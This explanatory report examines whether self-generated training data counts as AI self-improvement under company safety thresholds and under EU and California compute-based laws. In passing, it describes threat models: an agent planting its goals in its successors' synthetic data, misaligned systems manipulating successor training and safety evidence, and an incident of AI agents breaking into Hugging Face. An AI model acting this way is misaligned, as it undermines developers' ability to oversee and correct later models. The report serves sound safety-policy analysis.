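# Does training an AI model on its own outputs count as self-improvement under safety thresholds?

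## What self-generated training data and risk thresholds are

Self-generated training data is material that an AI model writes and its developer then uses to train the same model or a later version. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use it routinely. Several of these companies also publish safety policies that call for stronger precautions once AI can greatly speed up AI development. OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, calls this risk category "AI Self-improvement". A model that gets better by training on its own answers has improved itself in an ordinary sense, but it is less clear whether the policies are meant to cover that kind of improvement.

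### How developers train a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of mostly human-written text through the model and adjusts the weights to bring each prediction closer to the word that actually followed. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

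Post-training is everything the developer does to the weights after pretraining. Part of it is imitation again, on a much smaller set of chosen examples such as worked solutions or good replies to questions. Another large part is reinforcement learning. The model makes its own attempts at a task, something scores them (a program, a person or another model), and the training procedure shifts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write out a perfect answer, because a score is enough. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, reports that by mid-2026 the stages after pretraining had begun to match or overtake it in computing power. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, so strictly speaking any model that has been through it has learned from self-generated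 data.

### Data the model writes itself

One reason to let a model write its own training examples is that expert-written ones are slow and expensive to collect. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) points out another: a model may benefit less from its teachers' corrections as it nears their level in a field. The paper also includes using a model to select the best web pages for a training set in its account of self-improvement, but those pages are not self-generated data because other people wrote them.

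The simplest use of self-generated data is self-training, which means training a model on its own answers, usually after keeping only those that pass a check. Suppose a developer has a model, A, and a million mathematics problems with known answers. Model A attempts all of them. A short program compares each final answer with the known one and discards the failures, which leaves, say, 600,000 worked solutions. The developer trains a copy of A on those solutions to produce model B, which solves more problems than A did. Model A wrote all the solutions, while people chose the problems, wrote the checking program and the training code, and decided to run the training.

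B can learn from text A could already produce because A gets many problems right on some tries and wrong on others, and training on only the right tries makes them more frequent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to STaR, a 2022 system by Zelikman and colleagues, in which a model wrote out its reasoning and then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

The effect of training a model on its own outputs depends on how those outputs are checked. Whatever judges an output is usually called a verifier, and it can be a proof checker, a test suite, a person, another model or the model itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word only for checks with a guarantee of soundness and calls the rest judges. It ranks the signals from formal proof checkers at the top down to a model's unaided opinion of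 itself, and finds that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when the signal ranks higher. A model that acts as its own verifier can still gain something if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. The generation-verification gap measures how much better a model's outputs become when the model's own judgment selects among them.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, or a close relative, but has an advantage, such as far more computation to spend on each problem or access to a reference solution that the student doesn't see. The student then learns to do in one attempt what the teacher could do only with that help. The literature doesn't separate self-distillation clearly from self-training. For example, *Agentic Large Language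 Models* classifies STaR, a self-training method, as self-distillation.

Self-play sets copies of a model to compete with one another or to write problems for one another. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go this way. With language models, a proposer commonly writes problems and a solver tries to answer them. *Search Self-play* (2025) distinguishes systems that train only the solver from later ones that train both roles, so that the problems can develop along with the ability to solve them. Its proposer also looks up information outside the model to make sure each question has a correct answer. People chose the problems in the run from A to B, but in self-play the model chooses at least some of them.

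### Safety policies and their thresholds

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules for which safeguards apply to dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds.

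A capability threshold is the level of ability or effect at which a developer's safety policy calls for more safeguards. The developer tests a model and tightens security or restricts use if the model has reached the threshold. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model named Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, given the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At that level, OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development, whereas the level below requires most of them only before release.

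Some thresholds bind the companies that wrote them more firmly than others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. These policies also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and OpenAI was preparing a new version of its own policy in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

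METR found that the three dangers listed most often across the policies are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering needed to build better AI. Faster research injures nobody by itself, but Anthropic includes it because a large enough acceleration could bring on all the other listed threats in quick succession. OpenAI is concerned that such systems could become harder for people to control.

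Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe the danger in more detail in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. If capabilities improve very fast, developers may not have time to test new protections, and governments may learn of a weapon-relevant ability too late to prepare for it. Theft also becomes more serious, because a stolen system that can improve itself keeps getting more dangerous. Handing research over to AI agents weakens oversight even when capabilities improve at an ordinary pace. In one of their examples, an agent with bad goals plants those goals in the synthetic data used to train its successors.

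Many people in the field share the worry. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample was small and not random. The interviewers had invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on intelligence explosions.

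### Three meanings of "self-improvement"

Chen and colleagues complain that the field uses terms like "self-refining", "self-rewarding" and "self-evolving" for work with very different aims. A safety threshold should distinguish three meanings of self-improvement: a model improved with data it generated, an AI doing the work of AI researchers, and a process whose improvements compound.

Even the most modest of these, improvement from a model's own data, has no agreed definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* counts distillation as self-improvement whenever the teacher and student are the same model, so a single round from A to B would qualify. Yang and colleagues require an iterative loop that runs without continuing human supervision, with each round building on the last, so a single round would not qualify however well B performs. They do allow outside help, such as verifiers and teacher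 models. Chen and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any system that takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, including a chatbot that corrects a mistake in its draft with no change to its weights.

Automated AI research is AI research done by an AI, which need not be improving itself. A model that finds a better training method for an unrelated model is doing AI research, while A, in the example, only solves mathematics problems. Most of the recent headlines about self-improvement concern automated AI research. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article, reports that Claude was writing 80 percent of Anthropic's code by May of that year. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had announced it now has an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and is aiming for an automated researcher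 by March 2028.

The line between these two meanings is blurry. METR's list of ways language models already contribute to AI research includes generating synthetic training data, alongside designing reward functions and general programming. Including it is partly reasonable, because without model A the developer might have had to pay people to write 600,000 solutions. But those people would be mathematics tutors rather than AI researchers, and the researchers would be the people who thought of hiring them.

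Compounding is the oldest of the three ideas. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently capable machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. The current term is recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it as a cycle in which each round of improvements must add to the capacity for further improvement. Such a cycle can involve people, several AI agents and automatic tests, and no program has to rewrite its own code. The fact that AI does a growing share of research work does not by itself show that such a cycle is under way. *ReSI* (2026) reports a similar distinction by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who separates self-improvement within a fixed algorithm from the recursive kind, in which each version is better at improving the next.

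Repeated training alone is therefore not enough to make improvement self-amplifying. Suppose the first round adds four points on some measure of ability, the next adds two, the next one, and so on. The total gain stays below eight points no matter how many rounds the developer runs. If each round added more than the one before, progress would speed up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this difference as a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, and places the start of self-amplifying improvement at a critical value of that number rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

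Companies also define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the phrase for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds "We are not there yet". OpenAI, in a statement quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "early signs" of it in current systems. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's definition is looser than Anthropic's.

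Genewein and colleagues think the gains from a model's own data could compound without an AI doing any research. Alongside improvement through better code and designs, they describe a data-driven loop in which the outputs of one generation become training material for the next. Their example is AlphaZero, whose play improved while its design stayed fixed. They add that ordinary language models may already be improving this way, since models now spend so much computation on each answer. Clymer and colleagues call this route "recursive learning", in which a model writes training data, trains on it and becomes better at writing training data. They stress that its power to produce rapid gains is speculative.

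The run from A to B falls well short of that. Chen and colleagues would call it bounded self-refinement, because the model improves against a fixed, external check. Nearly all the work they surveyed is of this type. They define open-ended recursive self-improvement as a process in which the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement, and A could change neither.

### What depends on the answer

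If every run like the one from A to B counts as self-improvement, models had already crossed the threshold before anyone wrote it down. AlphaZero (2017) and STaR (2022) both predate the first frontier safety policy, which came out in September 2023. Developers would have to apply their strongest safeguards to practically every model, including small academic ones, and the threshold would no longer distinguish dangerous systems from ordinary ones.

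Ruling out all such runs could miss a dangerous acceleration. B might write better training data than A did, and C, trained on B's data, might write better data still, with each step bigger and quicker than the last. People would still choose the problems and start every run, and no AI would have done a researcher's job, so a test of whether AI can replace researchers would not detect the acceleration. Yet new abilities would be arriving faster than anyone could test for them, which is the danger that Clymer and colleagues describe and the reason for having a threshold.

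In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a red line against any AI system improving itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The run from A to B and the accelerating series both have that approval and assistance, so the red line does not distinguish between them. Clymer and colleagues also observe that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

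Measuring the pace of progress directly would catch the accelerating series, and Anthropic's threshold includes such a measure. However, under its attribution condition, faster progress counts only if it is plausibly due in large part to AI doing research or engineering work, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power. Someone would then have to decide whether A's 600,000 solutions are more like AI research or engineering work or more like one of those other causes.

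## What the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google thresholds say

Whether A's 600,000 solutions count depends on the company, because each words its threshold differently. Each threshold specifies what the company measures and how much of it is enough. OpenAI and Anthropic measure what a model can do and how fast models are improving, not where the training data came from, so self-generated data matters only through its effect on those two things.

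The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying the existing thresholds to Astra in September. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as current. Google published version 3.1 of its policy in April 2026.

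### OpenAI's definition and its two levels

OpenAI defines its AI Self-improvement category as a system's capacity to speed up AI research, "including to increase the system's own capability". Read broadly, the quoted phrase would cover any increase in a system's own capability, so A would belong in the category once its solutions make B better. But if the increase has to come from faster research, A doesn't belong, because it did no research.

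The narrower reading fits the rest of the document better. OpenAI created the category by splitting up an older one, Model Autonomy, citing the danger of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". It also tracks only "net new" risks, meaning harms that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and AlphaZero was already learning from its own games in 2017. The company's later usage also supports this reading. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, uses the phrase "self-improvement loop" in the same sentence as a plan to build an automated AI researcher.

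A model reaches the High level when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The only safeguard OpenAI lists for this level is tighter security controls. A model that debugged the training code for the run from A to B would be doing such an assistant's work, but A only writes solutions, as a mathematics tutor would. However, the threshold depends on impact, and a developer might one day find that a model's data speeds up its research as much as giving every researcher an assistant would. The framework gives no method for comparing the two.

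The Critical level is for a model capable of "recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI defines this as either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a model "causing a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustainably for several months. Its example is going from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks. If "several months" means six, the model would have to produce about two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace in that time. OpenAI defines neither "several months" nor "generational improvement", a gap that *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

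Suppose model B, trained on model A's solutions, is a full generation better than A. In one ordinary sense A caused the improvement, because B would not exist without A's solutions. But the same is true of the checking program and the chips, and nobody would call the checking program a self-improving system. In a stricter sense, a model causes an improvement only if it does what the researchers did here, such as choosing the problems and deciding to train on the results.

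OpenAI's wording gives some support to both senses. The phrase "fully automated AI R&D" favours the stricter one, as does the label "lagging indicator" for the fivefold speed-up. An indicator is a sign of something else, here presumably full automation, so a speed-up that came from self-play under human direction would be a false alarm. However, OpenAI introduces both indicators with the words "defined as", and on that wording a fivefold speed-up caused by the model is Critical by definition. The harm that OpenAI lists beside the threshold is that new capabilities and risks could emerge too quickly for its oversight practices to identify them. That could happen just as easily if humans directed the research and a series of models improved through one another's data. The looser sense therefore seems defensible where a model's data is the main reason for the speed-up, though OpenAI probably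 had automated researchers in mind.

OpenAI trained both o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, so the 2024 baseline already includes gains from self-generated data. Continuing to use such data in the same way would not make progress five times faster than that baseline.

The framework's rules on which models OpenAI must test cover distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote adds that a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below the High level will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. That presumption suits the common case, in which a small student model imitates a larger teacher and ends up somewhat weaker, but it suits self-distillation less well because the aim there is to improve on the starting model.

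Most of these testing rules concern models that OpenAI intends to deploy. A developer could train B on A's solutions and use B only to write data for C, without releasing A or B. But OpenAI also covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and it will pick a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) for testing if it forecasts a severe risk during development. The intermediate models might therefore still be tested, though an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, would make the final decision in unclear cases.

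OpenAI has restricted training on a model's own attempts for a different reason. In the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. It also began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning with tools for models above a certain capability. OpenAI cited cybersecurity and the rapid progress of its internal research, and did not mention the AI Self-improvement threshold. A developer can evidently regulate a training method directly when the danger is what the model might do during training.

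OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The document uses the vocabulary more loosely than the *Preparedness Framework*, listing "self-improvement" and "autonomous self-improvement" separately as sources of loss of control. If the two terms mean different things, plain self-improvement must include some cases in which people stay involved, and the run from A to B might be one. The list doesn't change the thresholds, though, because the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks.

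### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic has a threshold for automated research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, but for now the company assesses only AI research. A company can reach the threshold in either of two ways.

Under the substitution route, Anthropic would reach the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, however the models gained that ability. Training a model on its own outputs would therefore meet the threshold only if the resulting model could do all those jobs, and exceptional ability in mathematics alone would not be enough.

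The acceleration route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities overall are improving at double the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering". A doubling caused by general productivity gains, extra staff or more computing power doesn't qualify. Finally, the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

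An expectation is enough to meet the threshold, so Anthropic could determine in November 2026 that it had met it on the basis of future models and its overall progress (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

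### What doubling the rate of progress means

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective. The result is a ninefold "effective scaleup", roughly as if the developer had used the old methods with nine times the computing power. Doubling the rate means making two years of such progress in one. Because the gains multiply, this is an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

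If computing power still grows threefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would require everything else to supply a 27-fold gain instead of the usual threefold one. Methods would have to advance by three normal years in one, since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. By its figures, even if twice the productivity brought two years of better methods in one, the total gain would be 3 × 9, or 27-fold, equal to one and a half years of normal progress.

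Suppose that in one year self-play supplies the missing ninefold gain, while human research and computing power grow as usual. The table compares that year with others that reach the same total by different means. Only the baseline and the 81-fold target are Anthropic's figures.

| Year | Computing power | Human research | AI research | Self-play | Effective scaleup | Attribution condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
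| Baseline | 3× | 3× | 1× | 1× | 9× | Irrelevant, since the rate hasn't doubled |
| AI does much of the research | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1× | 81× | Satisfied, if more acceleration looks likely |
| Many more chips | 27× | 3× | 1× | 1× | 81× | Fails |
| Self-play alone | 3× | 3× | 1× | 9× | 81× | Disputed |
| AI research and self-play | 3× | 3× | 3× | 3× | 81× | Depends on what "substantially" means |

Every year except the baseline year meets the pace condition, so the outcome depends on the attribution condition. Self-play alone does not meet that condition on its plain wording, because people devised the procedure, wrote the code and started the runs, and AI automated none of their research. A new training method that gets more out of the same chips is ordinary progress of the kind already in the baseline. If the gain came instead from using far more computing power for self-play, it would fall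 under a cause that Anthropic expressly excludes.

There is also a reasonable case that self-play counts under Anthropic's threshold. The causes Anthropic excludes are only examples, and self-play isn't among them. "Engineering" is a broad word, and engineers spend time building the tasks and automatic checks that models train on. A proposer that writes suitable problems takes over some of that work. The link to automation also only has to be plausible. This argument is fairly weak for A, which answers problems that people chose, but it gets stronger as models take over designing the problems and checks.

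The exclusion is awkward because, according to the notes to the July 2026 version, Anthropic's threshold is "intended to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". If self-play gains compounded, with each model producing better training problems than the last, the result would closely resemble that onset, but the attribution condition would exclude it. The requirement that the trend lead to greater acceleration would not bring it within the threshold, because a developer must meet both conditions.

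How self-generated data is classified also affects the baseline. Anthropic compares current progress with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research, and with the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three model generations. For example, progress might run at fourfold a year before developers relied on self-generated data and ninefold a year afterwards. If writing that data counts as a significant AI contribution, the ninefold years are excluded, and doubling the old rate means 4 × 4, or 16-fold, progress in a year. If it doesn't count, the threshold is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. A year of 30-fold progress would meet the threshold in the first case but not in the second.

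### How Anthropic's wording has changed

Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024, for systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research and one for the ability to dramatically accelerate effective scaling. The current version has no equivalent of the entry-level test, although Anthropic notes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

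Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 referred to compressing two years of 2018 to 2024 AI progress into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant doubling progress in capabilities. The difference is large, as the 27-fold and 81-fold totals show.

In July Anthropic also said that the threshold doesn't cover steady or slowing progress, even if progress would be far slower without advanced AI tools. Its reason was that the slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling out the speed-up from AI. The same reasoning applies to self-generated data. If human-written text ran short, and training on the model's own outputs kept progress at ninefold a year when it would otherwise have dropped to threefold, the developer would depend heavily on those outputs but still be far from the threshold.

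### Models that could tamper with their successors

A model that writes training data can endanger its successors even if progress is slow. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems, meaning those with goals their developers didn't intend, and it doesn't require AI progress to accelerate. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, enough that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they may have the opportunity to manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety.

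The run from A to B contains such an opportunity. The program checks only A's final answer, so anything A put into its reasoning would enter B's training data as long as the answer was right. An agent that plants its own goals in synthetic data, like the one Clymer and colleagues imagined, could exploit this kind of gap. A probably falls below the threshold, because a model that solves mathematics problems has little access to anything sensitive and no evident capacity for subterfuge. A general-purpose agent that wrote its successor's training data and also helped to run the company's computers would be much more likely to meet it.

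Above this threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out such sabotage. The argument could rest on monitoring, code review, limits on access, or evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive. For the automated research threshold, Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. The search would cover training data regardless of who wrote it, so it would apply to A's solutions whether or not they count as a form of self-improvement.

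### Google's levels and its reassessment rule

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains "Critical Capability Levels" for machine learning research and development. The 2025 version defined two. A model reached the acceleration level when its use had made AI development substantially faster than historical rates. It reached the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

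The acceleration level, in that wording, gave more support to the idea that self-generated data counts. A developer who trains on a model's outputs is using the model, and if progress speeds up as a result, it doesn't matter whether the model did any research. Anthropic's attribution condition leaves much less room for that argument. The automation level resembles Anthropic's substitution route, except that replacing one team would have been enough.

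The 2026 framework also allows Google to consider how far it has accelerated its own research, alongside formal tests, because it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does. With biological weapons or cyberattacks, an outsider might put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google's testers did. Google could therefore include an unexpected jump in research progress after a round of self-play in its assessment, even if the model did badly on tests of research skill.

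Google's reassessment rule is more useful for self-generated data than either level because it doesn't depend on any theory of self-improvement. Google assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. Before releasing a later version, Google must decide whether to reassess the model, and it does so if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the increase could undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable.

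After a post-training run, Google examines various checkpoints, considering their origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general ability tests. It may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Google doesn't have to decide whether the run was self-training, self-distillation or something else. If model B learned only from solutions written by model A, but is much better than A in a way that weakens A's safety case, Google still has to do another assessment.

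Google's rule for later versions is based on each new version's ability, so progress could accelerate across a series of models while each one stayed below the critical levels. Google can respond by testing more often, or by lowering the scores that prompt a closer look, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety margin is no longer adequate. The rule also concerns models intended for external release, so it may not apply to a model kept inside the company to generate training data for the next one.

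Frameworks from four other companies did not make self-training or synthetic data a trigger. Amazon's 2025 framework had a threshold for automated AI research that a model would reach by replacing human researchers. Microsoft's treated AI research as one of the expert tasks that an autonomous model might carry out. Meta's first framework, also from 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control.

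### Model A and its successors under each clause

The clauses lead to the same result for a single run but to different results for a fast series. Suppose B is followed by C, D and further models, each trained on data from the one before. Each model takes four weeks and is a full generation better than the last. Progress continues at this pace, more than twice Anthropic's baseline rate, for eight months. People still choose the problems and start every run. The entries for Google's two levels use the 2025 wording.

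| Clause | One run, from A to B | The fast series |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | No | Probably not, as the models assist no researchers |
| OpenAI, Critical: research agent | No | No |
| OpenAI, Critical: fivefold pace | No, one run isn't sustained | Yes, if supplying the data counts as "causing" |
| Anthropic, substitution | No | No, unless a later model can do the researchers' jobs |
| Anthropic, acceleration | No | Fast enough, but probably fails the attribution condition |
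| Anthropic, misaligned systems | No | Possible for later, more capable models |
| Google, acceleration level | No | Yes |
| Google, automation level | No | No, unless a later model can do a whole team's work |
| Google, reassessment before release | Yes, if B's gains could undermine the safety case | Yes, for each released version with such gains |

Under the looser sense of "causing", a model in the series could reach OpenAI's Critical level without ever reaching High, although OpenAI describes High as the earlier milestone. This counts against the looser sense and suggests that OpenAI was imagining a model that first helps researchers and later replaces them. Under the stricter sense, though, eight months of progress at five times the 2024 pace would not trigger any OpenAI level.

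The companies also attach different consequences to crossing a threshold. At the Critical level, OpenAI would have to stop the series until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans closer monitoring, ambitious security research and externally reviewed risk reports, but crossing its threshold does not automatically require it to stop. It promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Google requires adequate security for the model's weights. It also requires other safeguards before external release and high-risk internal use, but exempts "further development" from them. If a model's only job is to write training data for the next one, Google would have to decide whether that counts as internal use or further development.

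## What laws count: computing power, distillation and self-improvement

The company policies are based on what a model can do or how fast models are improving. Laws in the European Union, California and New York start instead from the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train a model. The largest training runs take more than 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion. Regulators can count operations without defining self-improvement, but they have to decide which ones to include, and in particular whether to include those model A performed while writing its million attempts.

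### What the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and take steps to keep the model safe and secure, though it can contest the classification. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay other rules, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the 10²⁵ threshold.

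The computing power used to generate synthetic data counts toward that threshold. An explanatory passage in the Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities to include in the total. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all computing power that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, it must count the operations used to generate that data, including any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100, because it needed all 100 to find those 10. For the run from A to B, the count would cover A's million attempts, including the 400,000 failures.

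This rule applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, and counts toward it only the computing power that directly updates the weights.

Under the guidelines, the systemic-risk count also excludes generating publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. It excludes failed experiments in generating data, if the developer discards the results, and training separate models that score outputs.

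In distillation, the developer must count the operations a teacher model uses to write the student's training data, but not those used to train the teacher. However, if the student starts from the teacher's weights, the developer must also count the computing power that produced those weights. B's count would therefore include all of A's if the developer built B by further training A, but not if it trained B from scratch on the same solutions.

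The exclusion for teachers applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which is puzzling when a model teaches itself. If the training of the original model, A, didn't count at all, a developer could leave out most of the computing power used to make the resulting model, B, by describing the last step as self-distillation. The sensible reading is that A's training counts once, as part of B's training, and the developer doesn't add it a second time for A's role as teacher.

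### How generated data can move a model across the line

For many large language models, the Commission estimates that training takes 6 operations per parameter per token. A parameter is roughly one weight, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, because the model only makes a prediction. Training takes about 4 more, because it also involves calculating how to adjust every weight.

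If a developer samples ten tokens for each one it keeps, generation takes 2 × 10 = 20 operations per parameter for each kept token, and training on that token takes 6. Generation therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the computation in self-training. It takes more computation than training whenever the developer samples more than three tokens for each one kept.

Suppose a developer trains a 200-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens of human-written text, then has it generate 10 trillion tokens and trains it further on the best 1 trillion.

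| Stage | Operations per parameter per token | Tokens | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human-written text | 6 | 6 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Training on the kept tokens | 6 | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the tokens | 2 | 10 trillion | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| **Sum without generation** | | | **8.4 × 10²⁴** |
| **Sum with generation** | | | **12.4 × 10²⁴** |

The model passes the EU's line of 10 × 10²⁴ only if generation is counted. If the developer published all 10 trillion tokens, generation would apparently no longer count, and the same model would fall below the line with its abilities unchanged. The count therefore depends partly on what a developer does with the data afterwards, though few companies would want to give competitors that much training data.

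The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent of the figure reported. An honest estimate of 9.6 × 10²⁴ for this model would be within that margin and below the threshold. Estimates must reflect the developer's best judgement, so a company couldn't deliberately choose the lowest figure the margin allows, but reasonable estimates could still fall on either side of the threshold.

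The run from A to B uses very little computing power by comparison. If A has 200 billion parameters and each attempt is 2,000 tokens long, writing a million attempts takes 8 × 10²⁰ operations and training on the 600,000 correct ones takes about 1.4 × 10²¹. The total is about 0.02% of the EU line, so a run like this could matter legally only if the model was already about to cross it.

### Self-improvement in the EU's Code of Practice

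Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer has to assess particular risks, including those from self-improvement. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter lists the capabilities that can create systemic risk. The list includes the ability to self-improve alongside self-replication, and has a separate entry for the ability to automate AI research.

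METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example policy for an imaginary developer that METR based mainly on the Code, makes the same distinction. It lists "self-improvement" and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as separate items among the possible causes of loss of control.

If the two are different, a developer can't rule out self-improvement just by showing that its model is bad at AI research. It also has to consider other ways the model could improve itself, and training on its own outputs is the obvious one. The case for counting self-generated data is therefore stronger under the Code than under OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds. But the entry concerns an ability of the model, and people chose the problems and started the training in the run from A to B, so it is doubtful that A "self-improves" in this sense. The Code also treats self-improvement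 as a possible source of risk and sets no level at which a developer must act, so a developer could examine the run, conclude that it doesn't make A harder to control, and continue.

Companies have considerable freedom in how they do this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* grades loss of control in three tiers, which describe how well a model completes complex projects, how aware it is of its situation and how well it evades monitoring. No tier mentions training data or the pace of research.

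### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that post-training can therefore bring a model above the threshold even if pretraining alone did not.

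The California definition doesn't mention synthetic data. One could argue that generating it is part of "training", or that it is preparation for training, like collecting web pages. The law does name reinforcement learning, so the operations used to generate the model's attempts there should count. In self-training, though, the developer may save the attempts to a file and fine-tune on them later. A developer who reads the statute narrowly could then exclude the operations used to generate them, although the two procedures are much alike.

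In the earlier calculation, training a trillion-parameter model on 12 trillion human-written tokens and 2 trillion tokens kept from its own output takes 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Counting the generation of 20 trillion tokens brings the total to 12.4 × 10²⁵. The model is therefore a frontier model in California only under the broad reading, but it exceeds the EU threshold under both readings.

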